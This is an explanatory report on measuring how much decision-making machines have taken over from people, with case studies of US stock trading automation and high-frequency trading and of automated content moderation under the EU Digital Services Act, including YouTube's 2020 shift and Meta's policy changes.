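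In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose remote work as the main cause of the fall in the junior share of new hires. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so firms may prefer experienced staff. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely those most exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, Lambert and Schindler find that each factor, when estimated alone, predicts a fall of about five percentage points in that share by 2025. When they estimate both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

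The timing gives their explanation some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The newsletter also suggests that the two causes are linked, because remote work turned junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. In a study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask finds lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from AI exposure. The management professor Peter Cappelli was unconvinced by Lambert and Schindler's paper, and told Fortune (2026) that it measures remote work and AI use only very indirectly.

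Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that in their data, controlling for remote work only narrows the gap from about 18 to 15 points. They also find the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home. They attribute the disagreement to different data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler say that they have not ruled out strong effects of AI, and that their results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

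Gan offers a different reason for doubt. Office and professional occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no detectable break after 2022, though the test could have missed a modest change. When Gan instead ranks occupations by AI exposure, using the same measure as Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the relative decline is steeper after 2022 than in the pandemic years, but not significantly steeper than in 2016–2019. The lack of a detectable break in the first test therefore weakens the claim that AI has started to replace execution in general, but doesn't settle whether AI has reduced hiring in particular occupations.

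The payroll figures are still useful for tracking employment, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates them monthly on a public dashboard. If remote work explains most of the gap, they are a poor warning sign for AI, because they mainly reflect a different pressure on young office workers. Even if AI explains the whole gap, the figures don't show whether the remaining staff make the decisions that the missing junior staff would have made or approve decisions a machine has already made.

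### The four questions of a sector reading

A sector reading therefore consists of answers to four questions about decisions. What fraction of cases does a machine decide without a person? What fraction of the machine's decisions does a person check? Who sets the rules? Who can stop the machine or reverse what it did? Companies hold most of the evidence and may want to seem advanced to investors and careful to regulators, so each answer needs a check against manipulation.

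The decision share is calculated from logs that record whether a person took part in each case, so it depends on what counts as a case. A trading program that splits one large order into a hundred small ones could be counted as making one decision or a hundred. A company can lower its share by counting a case as human whenever an employee clicked "approve", or raise it by including trivial cases that no person ever handled. A monitor should define a case in advance, report high-stakes cases separately and give the number of cases as well as the percentage.

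Calculating the review rate requires records of which decisions people checked, how long each check took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the decision. The rate counts only checks by people, so in the example of the reports it falls from 40% to 20%, while Gan's checked share, which includes mechanical checks, falls from 60% to 40%. Staffing figures provide an independent test of how thorough the reviews could be. If 50 reviewers each work seven hours a day and their employer claims 100,000 reviews a day, the average review takes less than 13 seconds.

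Reviewers can also meet a quota without paying attention. Plants used to make operators keep a log so that they would watch the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Inserting errors deliberately can expose this inattention. A company can also send reviewers the easiest cases, but drawing cases at random prevents this.

To find out who sets the rules, a monitor needs a record of who proposed each change, who approved it and what they knew about its effects. For a learned model, the record should cover the choice of training data, the training goal and the thresholds at which the model acts. Contracts matter too, because a firm that buys a model may be unable to change it. A committee that approves whatever thresholds the software recommends would still appear in the minutes to be in control. A monitor could test this by asking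 how often the committee rejected or changed a proposal and whether its members could explain why.

Records of overrides, appeals and shutdowns show how often people stop an automated system or reverse its decisions. Few reversals may mean only that complaining is difficult or that people never learn that a machine decided their case. A company can keep the number low by making appeals slow or by letting the same software decide them. A company can also point to an off switch that nobody has ever used. A drill gives better evidence, because staff switch the machine off, handle real cases for a day, and record how long the change took and how much work they got through.

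People can have more or less power over an automated system than their formal permissions suggest. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. A list of people allowed to override the machine might have omitted those operators, even though they could run the plant without it.

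## How algorithms came to dominate stock trading

Stock trading is a good place to try the four questions because in the US much of the change from human to machine decisions took only a few years, and the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), measured it soon afterwards. According to the SEC (2010), people traded shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) mainly by hand until October 2006. Those shares made up nearly 80% of the value of the US stock market. By 2012, virtually all US share trading was automated, according to *Written Testimony to the United States Senate* by Tabb (2012), the head of a market research firm.

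### From the trading floor to the data centre

In 2005, an order to buy shares in a NYSE-listed company usually went to the exchange's trading floor, where a specialist, the dealer responsible for that company's shares, ran an auction among buyers and sellers. Specialists quoted prices and matched orders. In return for this position, they had duties such as trading with their firm's own money when buyers or sellers were missing. Even small orders eligible for immediate execution took an average of 10.1 seconds to fill in January 2005.

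Today software does nearly all of this. In Tabb's account of a private investor's order, the broker's system first checks whether the broker wants to take the other side of the trade itself, which is legal if the price is at least as good as the best displayed price. It then looks for a match in the broker's dark pool, a private trading system that does not display its orders. If there is no match, it tries the broker's other clients and then other brokers' systems. It sends the order to an exchange only if all of these fail, and the exchange must pass the order on if a rival displays a better price. The process typically takes less than a second.

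If other traders notice that a pension fund wants a million shares, they can buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price. The fund's broker therefore uses a program that splits the large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to different markets over time. The fund chooses a general strategy, such as buying quickly wherever shares are available or waiting for sellers to come, and the program decides when and where to send each child order.

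The other side of the trade is often a program too. In passive market making, a trading firm offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Its computers may post orders at many prices and cancel 90% or more of them, often within a second. The SEC found that in many markets such firms had largely replaced the human specialists. Most of these firms had none of the specialists' obligations, and the SEC asked whether they should take on similar ones.

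| Decision | On the NYSE floor | In an electronic market |
|---|---|---|
| Which shares to own | Investor or fund manager | Investor or fund manager, except when a trading firm's program buys for the firm |
| How to split a large order, and when to send each part | Broker | Broker's program, following a strategy the customer chose |
| Where to send the order | Broker, usually to one exchange | Routing software, choosing among dozens of markets |
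| What prices to offer other traders | Specialist | Market-making program |
| How much money to risk | The firm's managers | The firm's managers |

People still make the less frequent decisions. Fund managers choose what to own, and the staff of trading firms design the strategies, limit losses and supply the capital. Anyone can still place orders personally, and Tabb thinks the market has never been cheaper or more efficient for small investors. But he considers people who trade over minutes or hours without sophisticated systems "completely out-gunned", with very little chance of steady profits.

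### A rule change set the pace

Computers could trade shares long before the NYSE relied on them. By the time of the SEC's review, trading in shares listed on Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, had been highly automated for more than a decade. Traders in NYSE shares could buy the same computers, but they did most of their trading on the floor until late 2006.

US rules restricting trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than one displayed in another market, help to explain the delay. The rules protected investors, but they also protected slow exchanges. If a specialist on the NYSE floor was displaying the best price, a faster electronic market could not simply ignore it, even though reaching it might take ten seconds and the price might have changed by then. The system that carried orders between exchanges was partly manual.

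In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS (National Market System), which required markets to respect a price displayed on another market only if a computer could trade against it immediately and automatically. Manual quotes lost their protection, so rival markets could trade past them. In October 2006 the NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its quotes, and the SEC calls the regulation an important reason for the change.

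The NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks then fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009. Over the same period, the average time to complete a small order on the exchange fell from 10.1 to 0.7 seconds. Daily volume in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.1 to 5.9 billion shares. The number of trades rose much faster, from 2.9 to 22.1 million a day, as the average trade shrank from 724 to 268 shares. That is an increase from about 120 to more than 900 trades per second over a trading day of six and a half hours.

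The NYSE's loss of market share is an imperfect measure of delegation, because an order that moves from one automated exchange to another has not moved from a person to a machine. It is better evidence that the old rule had kept customers from leaving. In a 2004 survey by Tabb's firm, 71% of institutional investors' traders named the NYSE's specialists and market structure as their biggest difficulty in trading US shares. Many of them evidently wanted an alternative before the rules changed.

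The SEC names technology as a primary driver of the change and regulation as another influence. The comparison with Nasdaq supports the view that technology alone was not enough, but it is not a clean test. Competing dealers had always traded Nasdaq shares, and that system may have been easier to automate than an auction run by one person. Still, someone who tracked only the speed and price of computers would have had trouble predicting when the NYSE would change. Anyone monitoring other sectors should also track the rules that keep people involved, such as a legal requirement for a doctor's or an official's signature.

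In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC proposes to end the ban on trade-throughs for shares altogether. It argues that markets are now so automated and well connected that competition, together with brokers' duty to seek the best terms for their customers, makes the ban unnecessary. The plan was still a proposal when Basar (2026) reported on it in September in *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*. Repeal would be unlikely to bring manual trading back, since exchanges and brokers have spent two decades building electronic systems, which suggests that a rule can speed up delegation that its later repeal does not undo.

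### How much trading is high-frequency

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a very fast kind of algorithmic trading in which firms hold positions briefly and usually trade for their own account. A program that splits a pension fund's orders into smaller ones is therefore algorithmic but not high-frequency. Tabb's "virtually all" refers to automation in general, whereas the better-known percentages refer only to HFT, so confusing them can make automation seem half as widespread as it is.

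Neither law nor regulation defines HFT precisely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, so estimates depend on who makes them. Tabb's firm estimated the share of US volume each year, while the SEC's review summarised estimates from others. *ESMA* (2014), a note by the law firm CMS, reports the results of a study by the European markets regulator. The most recent figure comes from O'Connor, a broker's head of market structure, in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (2025). Academics have used data in which Nasdaq identified the HFT firms, and *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages.

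| Period | Trading covered | HFT share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | US shares | 61% of volume | Tabb |
| 2009 | US shares | Typically 50% of volume or higher | SEC, summarising other estimates |
| 2009 | 120 stocks on Nasdaq | 29% to 58% of volume, depending on the counting rule | Calculated from Ibikunle and colleagues |
| 2012 | US shares | 51% of volume | Tabb |
| May 2013 | 100 stocks from nine EU countries | 24% to 43% of value | European regulator, reported by CMS |
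| 2025 | US shares | About 45% of volume, including other non-bank market makers | O'Connor |

In the Nasdaq row, the HFT share depends heavily on how trades are counted. HFT firms accepted a price another trader had posted in 33.1% of volume, and posted the price another trader accepted in 25.0%. These figures overlap when there is an HFT firm on both sides of a trade, so they can't simply be added. Counting every trade with an HFT firm on at least one side gives a share between 33% and 58%, depending on the overlap. Giving each side of a trade half the credit gives 29%. The European regulator's range is almost as wide, although it covers the same shares in the same month.

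Tabb's figures give the most reliable comparison over time, and they fell by ten percentage points in three years. O'Connor's 45% would continue the decline, but it covers a wider group of firms than Tabb's figures do, so the share of HFT firms alone may be lower. It is also an estimate from a company that sells trading services.

A more independent current figure would be hard to produce because public data do not show which trades involve HFT firms. Ibikunle and colleagues try to get around this by training a machine learning model on the 2009 Nasdaq data, which identify HFT firms. The model predicts HFT's share of trading in a stock on a given day from 24 public measures, such as volume and price swings. They trained it on the first half of the year, tested it on the second, and then applied the method to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

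The researchers also checked whether their estimates responded as expected to market changes. The estimates fell after one exchange introduced a deliberate delay in 2017, which makes speed less valuable, and rose after Nasdaq upgraded its data feed in 2011. In Paris, where the researchers could also see which trades were HFT, a model trained on 2009 data predicted HFT's share of trading as accurately for 2017 as for 2010. The method could still miss a new kind of HFT that leaves different traces in the public data, but it offers a way to track delegation in other sectors where companies have released detailed records only once.

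### A forecast from the years of fast growth

An analyst forecasting HFT's share of US trading at the end of 2009 could have started from the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few users remain to convert. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve, in which the odds of using the technology, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a share *p*, grow by the same factor each year.

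If the share was 30% in 2005 and Tabb's figure of 61% for 2009 is right, the odds rose from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.61/0.39 = 1.56, or about 38% a year. This rate is uncertain because the 2005 figure is a rough assumption and the 2009 figure is an estimate from one firm's method. If the odds kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 4.1 in 2012, a share of 80%, and about 277 in 2025, a share of over 99%.

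Tabb estimated HFT's share of volume at 51% for 2012, and O'Connor estimated it at about 45% for 2025. The forecast was therefore too high by 29 percentage points after three years and by more than 50 after sixteen. Forecasts from other starting figures are also too high, because a logistic curve that has been rising can never turn down. If HFT had 20% of volume in 2005, the forecast for 2012 is 86%. If it had 50%, the forecast is 69% for 2012 and 90% for 2025.

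One reason for the failure is that the years of fast growth included a one-time boost to automated trading from Regulation NMS. Competition then made HFT less attractive. Tabb estimates that HFT firms' profits from US shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion, or from 1.3 cents to 0.3 cents for every $100 traded. He describes a cycle in which a rule change creates a profitable strategy, investors notice that it costs them money, and their brokers find ways to protect them.

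The curve also assumed that HFT could reach 100%. A market-making firm needs other people to trade with, and many of those are funds and private investors who hold shares for years. Their orders became automated without becoming high-frequency. A forecast close to 100% would therefore have been badly wrong for HFT but about right for algorithmic trading as a whole. When HFT's share fell from 61% to 51%, most of the orders that HFT firms no longer traded went through other programs, so the fall did not mean that people were regaining control.

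### Did other markets follow?

If share trading is an early warning sign for the wider economy, it should at least give some warning about other financial markets, which have similar firms, customers and computers. The clearest case of one market following another is within share trading itself. Trading in Nasdaq shares was highly automated before 2000, and trading in NYSE shares changed over from late 2006. Someone watching Nasdaq therefore had at least six years' warning, although the exact length depended on when the SEC would act.

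Automated trading also spread unevenly among stocks. Tabb explains that a market maker earns a small margin on each share it trades, so volume matters more than the size of the margin. A stock that trades ten million shares a day at a one-cent margin offers up to $100,000, while one that trades a thousand shares at a one-dollar margin offers $1,000. Exchanges used to require their market makers to trade both busy and quiet stocks, and profits from the busy ones subsidized the quiet ones. Electronic firms without that duty moved quickly into the busy stocks and ignored the rest. Tabb thinks this made less popular stocks harder to trade, even as average figures for the market improved.

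The same arithmetic suggests an order in which trading in other assets would be automated. Index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, are standardised and heavily traded, and automated trading reached them early. Tabb describes computers that constantly compare the prices of index futures and exchange-traded funds and buy whichever is cheaper. By late 2011, a working group advising the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, was listing the features of HFT, including algorithms that make decisions "for each individual transaction without human direction". A program that trades shares against futures needs fast access to both markets, so trading in the two is likely to be automated at about the same time, and watching one would give little warning about the other.

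Corporate bond trading should automate much later. A company usually has one main kind of share but may have dozens of bonds with different interest rates and repayment dates, many of which rarely trade, so a market-making program would have little volume to earn from. The timing for currencies and US government bonds (Treasuries) is harder to predict. The main currencies and the newest Treasuries trade heavily, which favours automation. But much of this trading is directly between banks and their customers, and Regulation NMS, which did much to speed up automation at the NYSE, did not apply to it.

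That order is an inference from how the markets work, not a measured result. Testing it would require dated figures for futures, currencies, Treasuries and corporate bonds that all count machine decisions the same way. The SEC's review covered only shares, and the Congressional Research Service reported that the CFTC was still considering whether to define HFT. Without comparable figures, a monitor may be able to guess which market will automate next, but not when.

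### The crash of 6 May 2010

In January 2010 the SEC asked the public whether trading firms using fast programs supplied more or less liquidity in times of stress. Liquidity is the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price. Answers were due by 21 April. On 6 May the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within several minutes and quickly recovered. The Congressional Research Service describes this "Flash Crash" as one of the largest falls within a single day in the index's history.

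After a joint investigation, the SEC and the CFTC concluded that HFT had not caused the crash but might have made it worse. It could plausibly have done so because HFT firms can cancel their offers to buy within a fraction of a second, whereas specialists had a duty to keep trading. Critics call such offers phantom liquidity because they may disappear when investors need them. Tabb names faulty market data as another contributing factor. Trading programs treat the prices they receive as correct unless they are wildly wrong, and people no longer look at the data before each order.

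Defenders of HFT reply that it makes trading cheaper in normal times, but Ibikunle and colleagues find that this depends on the kind of HFT. When HFT firms posted more of the prices, the gap between buying and selling prices was smaller, by 28% for a one-standard-deviation increase. When they accepted more of the prices posted by others, the gap was 38% larger. Ibikunle and colleagues warn against reading these figures as exact causal effects.

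They also argue that the Flash Crash may be a poor guide to longer crises. Earlier evidence about HFT under stress, including Kirilenko and colleagues' work on the crash, came mainly from short episodes or from 2008, when HFT was still developing. In the COVID-19 crisis of 2020, trading became more expensive overall, but the link between price-posting HFT and smaller gaps between buying and selling prices grew 28% stronger. Public data do not identify HFT firms, so this finding relies on the model's estimates of their activity.

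For a monitor, the speed of the crash matters as much as its cause, because prices fell and recovered before anyone could study what was happening. The programs were using authority that firms had already given them, in conditions that their designers may not have expected.

### Reading the sector

Machines make close to 100% of the decisions in US share trading if each order counts as a decision. Tabb notes that investment managers typically cut orders for a million shares into lots of 100 or 200. At 200 shares each, a fund manager's single decision to buy becomes 5,000 child orders. Machines make 99.98% of the decisions if all of these count, and none if only the choice to buy counts. A monitor should therefore report one figure for carrying out trades and another for choosing investments. The second is lower, but the share of trading done by high-frequency trading (HFT) firms is not a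 substitute for it, because those firms usually hold shares too briefly to be choosing long-term investments.

People review practically no trades beforehand, because more than 900 happen per second, too many for anyone to approve. They check results afterwards and in bulk. According to the SEC, brokers and their clients judge the cost of a whole parent order or portfolio instead of each child order. Markets also have to publish monthly statistics on how well they carry out orders. These checks can show that a program is expensive, but they come too late to prevent a sudden failure.

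People still set the rules, but no single group sets them all. The SEC decides which prices a market must respect, exchanges decide how to handle each type of order, and trading firms write or buy the strategies. The people involved may not know one another's rules. Tabb testified in 2012 that exchanges offered dozens of order types, some poorly explained, and that no dark pool had ever fully convinced his firm that it was open about how it matched orders. None of the volume figures separates programs that follow written instructions from programs that learned from data, so they don't show how far people have also stopped writing the rules.

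A firm's staff can in principle stop its own programs, although Tabb asked why nobody had done so in time when software at the trading firm Knight Capital failed in 2012. Taking all the work back from machines would be much harder. By O'Connor's count, the US market handled an average of 17.1 billion shares a day in the first eight months of 2025, far more than people could trade by hand on an exchange floor. Professionals had doubts about the system but didn't want to leave it. In a survey of 260 of them two weeks after the Knight failure, 34% rated confidence in the market as poor or very poor, up from 15% after the Flash Crash. Their favourite remedy was fewer places to trade, and 30% of the asset managers and hedge funds wanted the market to slow down, but programs would still make the trades under either change.

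## How much content moderation machines decide

Since 2023, EU law has required online platforms to publish whether a person or a program made each moderation decision, which public trading data do not show for orders. Monitors therefore have billions of records on who decides what happens to posts, videos and adverts. However, the platforms fill in these records themselves, and researchers who compared them with the companies' other reports found large contradictions.

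### From upload to appeal

Moderation software works either by matching or by prediction (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*). Matching compares each upload with material that is already banned. The platform turns each banned image or video into a short code, called a hash, and computes the same kind of code for every new upload. If the codes match, the software blocks the upload. Platforms use matching mainly for terrorist and copyrighted material. People decide what goes on the list of banned material, and they sometimes get involved again if the uploader complains.

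Platforms use prediction for material that nobody has judged before. A classifier, a model trained on past decisions, scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and the company sets thresholds on the score. Suppose a platform removes everything above 0.95 and sends everything between 0.60 and 0.95 to human reviewers. If 10,000 posts a day score above 0.60 and 6,000 of those score above 0.95, the machine decides 60% of the cases. If a manager lowers the upper threshold to 0.90, which catches another 2,000 posts, the machine decides 80%, although the software has not improved.

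A lower threshold usually means more wrongful removals. Engineers measure the trade-off with precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that companies gave the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so its software missed about half of the violations. It also reported an accuracy of 100%, which means little because a filter that removed nothing would also be right about nearly every post. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts and only 0.15% for users' own content.

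Posts that score between the thresholds join a queue for human review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its software chooses posts for this queue by how severe the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Users can also report posts, including ones the software missed, and so can trusted flaggers, which are organisations that national authorities recognise as experts in illegal content.

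More recently, companies have begun to put a language model between the classifier and the human reviewers. The model decides cases the classifier could not settle, and people review only what remains. The author of a removed post can appeal, and either a person or software decides the appeal.

### The 43% headline

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. Each statement records whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The database does not contain the content itself, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so nobody can use it alone to check whether a decision was right.

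In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements of reasons for moderation decisions from 367 platforms over the previous six months, or about 245 per second. The same page reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

Most of the statements come from Google Shopping, a service that lists products from online shops, so the overall figures don't show that people still take part in more than half of the moderation decisions on social media. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) report in *The DSA Transparency Database* that Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements in the database's first 100 days. Maynard finds in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that it still files the large majority, almost all of them about product listings, and warns that nearly any total across platforms mostly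 measures Google Shopping. Of the three violations that the Commission lists as most common, one concerns unsafe or prohibited products and another concerns consumer information.

A made-up example shows what this does to the average. Suppose a shopping service files 80% of all statements and automates 30% of its decisions, while the other platforms file 20% and automate 95%. The average is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 43%. If the shopping service doubles its filings and nothing else changes, the average drops to 37%, even though no decisions have moved from machines back to people. The average would also be 43% if the shopping service automated 54% of its decisions and the other platforms none, so with this mix, the figure is compatible with the other platforms automating everything or nothing.

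The headline also omits every post that software examined and left up, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. Most posts break no rule, so these unrecorded decisions probably far outnumber the recorded ones.

### What each platform reports

Separate figures for each platform are more informative. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements that eight large social platforms filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. Trujillo and colleagues (2025) analysed 353 million statements from the same platforms over the first 100 days of that period. The table's numbers of statements and human moderators come from Papaevangelou and Votta, and its entries on automation come from Trujillo and colleagues.

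| Platform | Statements in four months | Most common entry on automation | Human moderators reported for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 235.1 million | Software found the content and decided alone (92%) | 5,827 |
| Facebook | 95.8 million | Software found the content, decision partially automated (99%) | 1,362, shared with Instagram |
| Pinterest | 72.7 million | People found the content, decision partially automated (98%) | 1,963 |
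| YouTube | 22.1 million | Software found the content, a person decided (51%) | 1,974 |
| Instagram | 11.2 million | Software found the content, decision partially automated (93%) | 1,362, shared with Facebook |
| Snapchat | 1.4 million | People found the content and decided (74%) | 1,545 |
| X | 0.6 million | People found the content and decided (100%) | 2,496 |
| LinkedIn | 0.05 million | Software found the content, a person decided (64%) | 146 |

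YouTube marked 28% of its statements as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none. Across all eight platforms the fully automated share was about 50%, and nearly all of that came from TikTok.

The DSA also requires large platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with totals for each kind of action, and Meta's reports show far more automation than the database does. For April to September 2023, Meta reported that software automatically made 94% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts and 98% of Instagram's. If those rates also held for Meta's statements in the database, the fully automated share for the eight platforms would be about 73% instead of 50%. This is a rough estimate, because the reports cover an earlier period and more than half of Meta's statements concern accounts instead of posts.

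Meta may have called its decisions partially automated because employees check the accuracy of its software. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label because nobody takes part in the decision itself. They would count these cases towards Meta's decision share, and a later check by an employee towards the review rate.

Staffing figures make it harder to believe that a person considered every case. Facebook and Instagram filed 107 million statements in four months. If Meta's 1,362 moderators had worked on all of them, each would have handled about 640 a day without a day off, or one every 40 seconds in a seven-hour shift. That pace is possible for simple cases, but it leaves no time for posts that moderators examined and left up. Meta may also have used staff not included in that count.

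TikTok, by contrast, reported more automation in the database than in its transparency report. In the report for September 2023, it attributed 45% of its content removals, excluding adverts, to software, but in its database statements the figure was 95%. X marked every statement as fully manual, even though it reported elsewhere that software had carried out 74% of its two million actions against accounts. X also claimed to have acted on every item on the day it appeared, which is implausible for purely manual work.

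These problems persisted in the 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 examined in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025). X still described 99% of its decisions as manual. TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn filed some statements that dated the moderation before the post was created, including more than 12,000 from TikTok on one day. These were a tiny share of the total, but a basic check would have caught them.

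The Commission standardised the transparency reports from July 2025, so that researchers could compare them with the database automatically. In their 2026 paper, Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. In its transparency report, X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative, but it recorded none in the database. Meta still recorded no fully automated decisions. Pinterest recorded 99% of its decisions as partially automated, but in its report it described most of its moderation as fully automated.

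TikTok's figures are the best available for tracking a trend. Its fully automated share was 92% in late 2023 and 91% in late 2025, by which time its two kinds of report gave roughly the same figure. TikTok also reported the most human moderators in 2023, with one for every 21,000 users, compared with one for every 211,000 at YouTube. Papaevangelou and Votta suggest that TikTok may use software for most cases and people for the more difficult ones.

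### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of COVID-19 and let its software remove more videos without human review. This was close to an experiment on what the reviewers had contributed, because the reason for the change had nothing to do with how well the software worked. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that the company removed more videos from April to June, the first full quarter under this arrangement, than in any earlier quarter.

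The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal and reinstatement figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the share of appeals that succeeded from Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. The table also includes two figures calculated from these, appeals per 100 removals and first-quarter reinstatements.

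| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

Users appealed against almost the same share of removals as before, but were twice as likely to win. Reinstated videos rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals, so at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes. The real rate was probably higher, because few people appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many owners may not have noticed or cared. But people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, so it would be wrong to infer from the appeals that half of all removals were mistakes.

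The software's additional mistakes resulted partly from a choice by YouTube's managers. In sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, they accepted lower accuracy rather than leave more doubtful videos up, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The experiment therefore measures the effect of this choice together with the loss of reviewers. The managers also limited the harm by issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to a channel's closure, only when a person had reviewed the video.

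By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), which quotes the newspaper's article by Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy, puts the review team at 10,000. YouTube could return decisions to people within about six months because it still had trained reviewers.

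### Meta changes course twice

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would scale back automated moderation because its systems had been making too many mistakes. The systems would focus on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, the company would generally wait until somebody reported a post. In the same year, Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

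When a platform stops looking for minor violations, software's share of removal decisions can fall without people deciding any more cases. Suppose software makes 900 of a platform's 1,000 daily removals and people make the other 100. If the platform stops looking for minor violations that accounted for 500 of the software's removals, the software's share drops from 90% to 80%. People still decide 100 cases a day, and the 500 minor violations go unreviewed.

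Meta's EU statements do not show clearly whether the announcement changed much there. Facebook filed about 1.06 million statements a day between March and October 2024 and about 1.0 million a day in the second half of 2025. Instagram's daily figure fell from about 1.23 million to 0.29 million. The two services share rules and moderators, so one change of policy should have affected both. More than three quarters of Meta's statements in late 2025 concerned accounts, so a change in how Meta treats minor posts could be hard to see in these totals.

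Meta also cut its human moderation workforce in 2025 by ending a contract with Telus, a Canadian company that moderated content for it in Barcelona. The Spanish union CCOO said this affected 2,059 workers. Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, a Vietnamese report on the cuts, reports Meta's claim that AI already handled about 90% of its moderation work. Meta denied that ending the contract would reduce its capacity to moderate.

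In March 2026 Meta announced a wider plan to deploy more advanced AI over several years, once it consistently outperformed the company's current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot* quotes the company's examples of suitable work, including repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The Tech Portal reports that Meta has relied on tens of thousands of contract moderators in countries including the US, India, Spain and the Philippines.

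Language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If software already decided 90 of every 100 cases and language models took over half of the other ten, machines' share of decisions would rise only from 90% to 95%, but human reviewers would lose half their work. In a highly automated sector, employment can therefore change much more than machines' share of decisions.

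Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. The error rate depends on which decisions Meta counts as correct, and Meta has an interest in choosing a standard that favours its plan. But one employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change. Others told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two thirds and that the software struggles with nuance, especially outside English.

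*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that the campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. One group's records are weak evidence of a rise, since more people may have known to contact it in 2026.

Papaevangelou and Votta mention that TikTok also dismissed 300 moderators in Amsterdam in 2024, and they see this as a hint that the company is relying more on automation. But TikTok's fully automated share was no higher in late 2025 than in 2023. The company may have needed fewer people for the remaining cases, or may have moved the work to another country. The database does not record who reviewed a case or where, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

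### Technology or politics?

Better software explains part of the trend. Older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, and Meta expects language models to handle both better and to cover far more languages. Cost is another reason. The Financial Times reported that the change should save Meta billions a year, although the company says its motive is quality.

Meta's retreat in January 2025 has no such technical explanation, because its software had not become worse. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a return to free expression and referred to the recent US election. Politics seems to have had more influence than technology and cost on which violations Meta looks for, but less on who handles the cases it finds.

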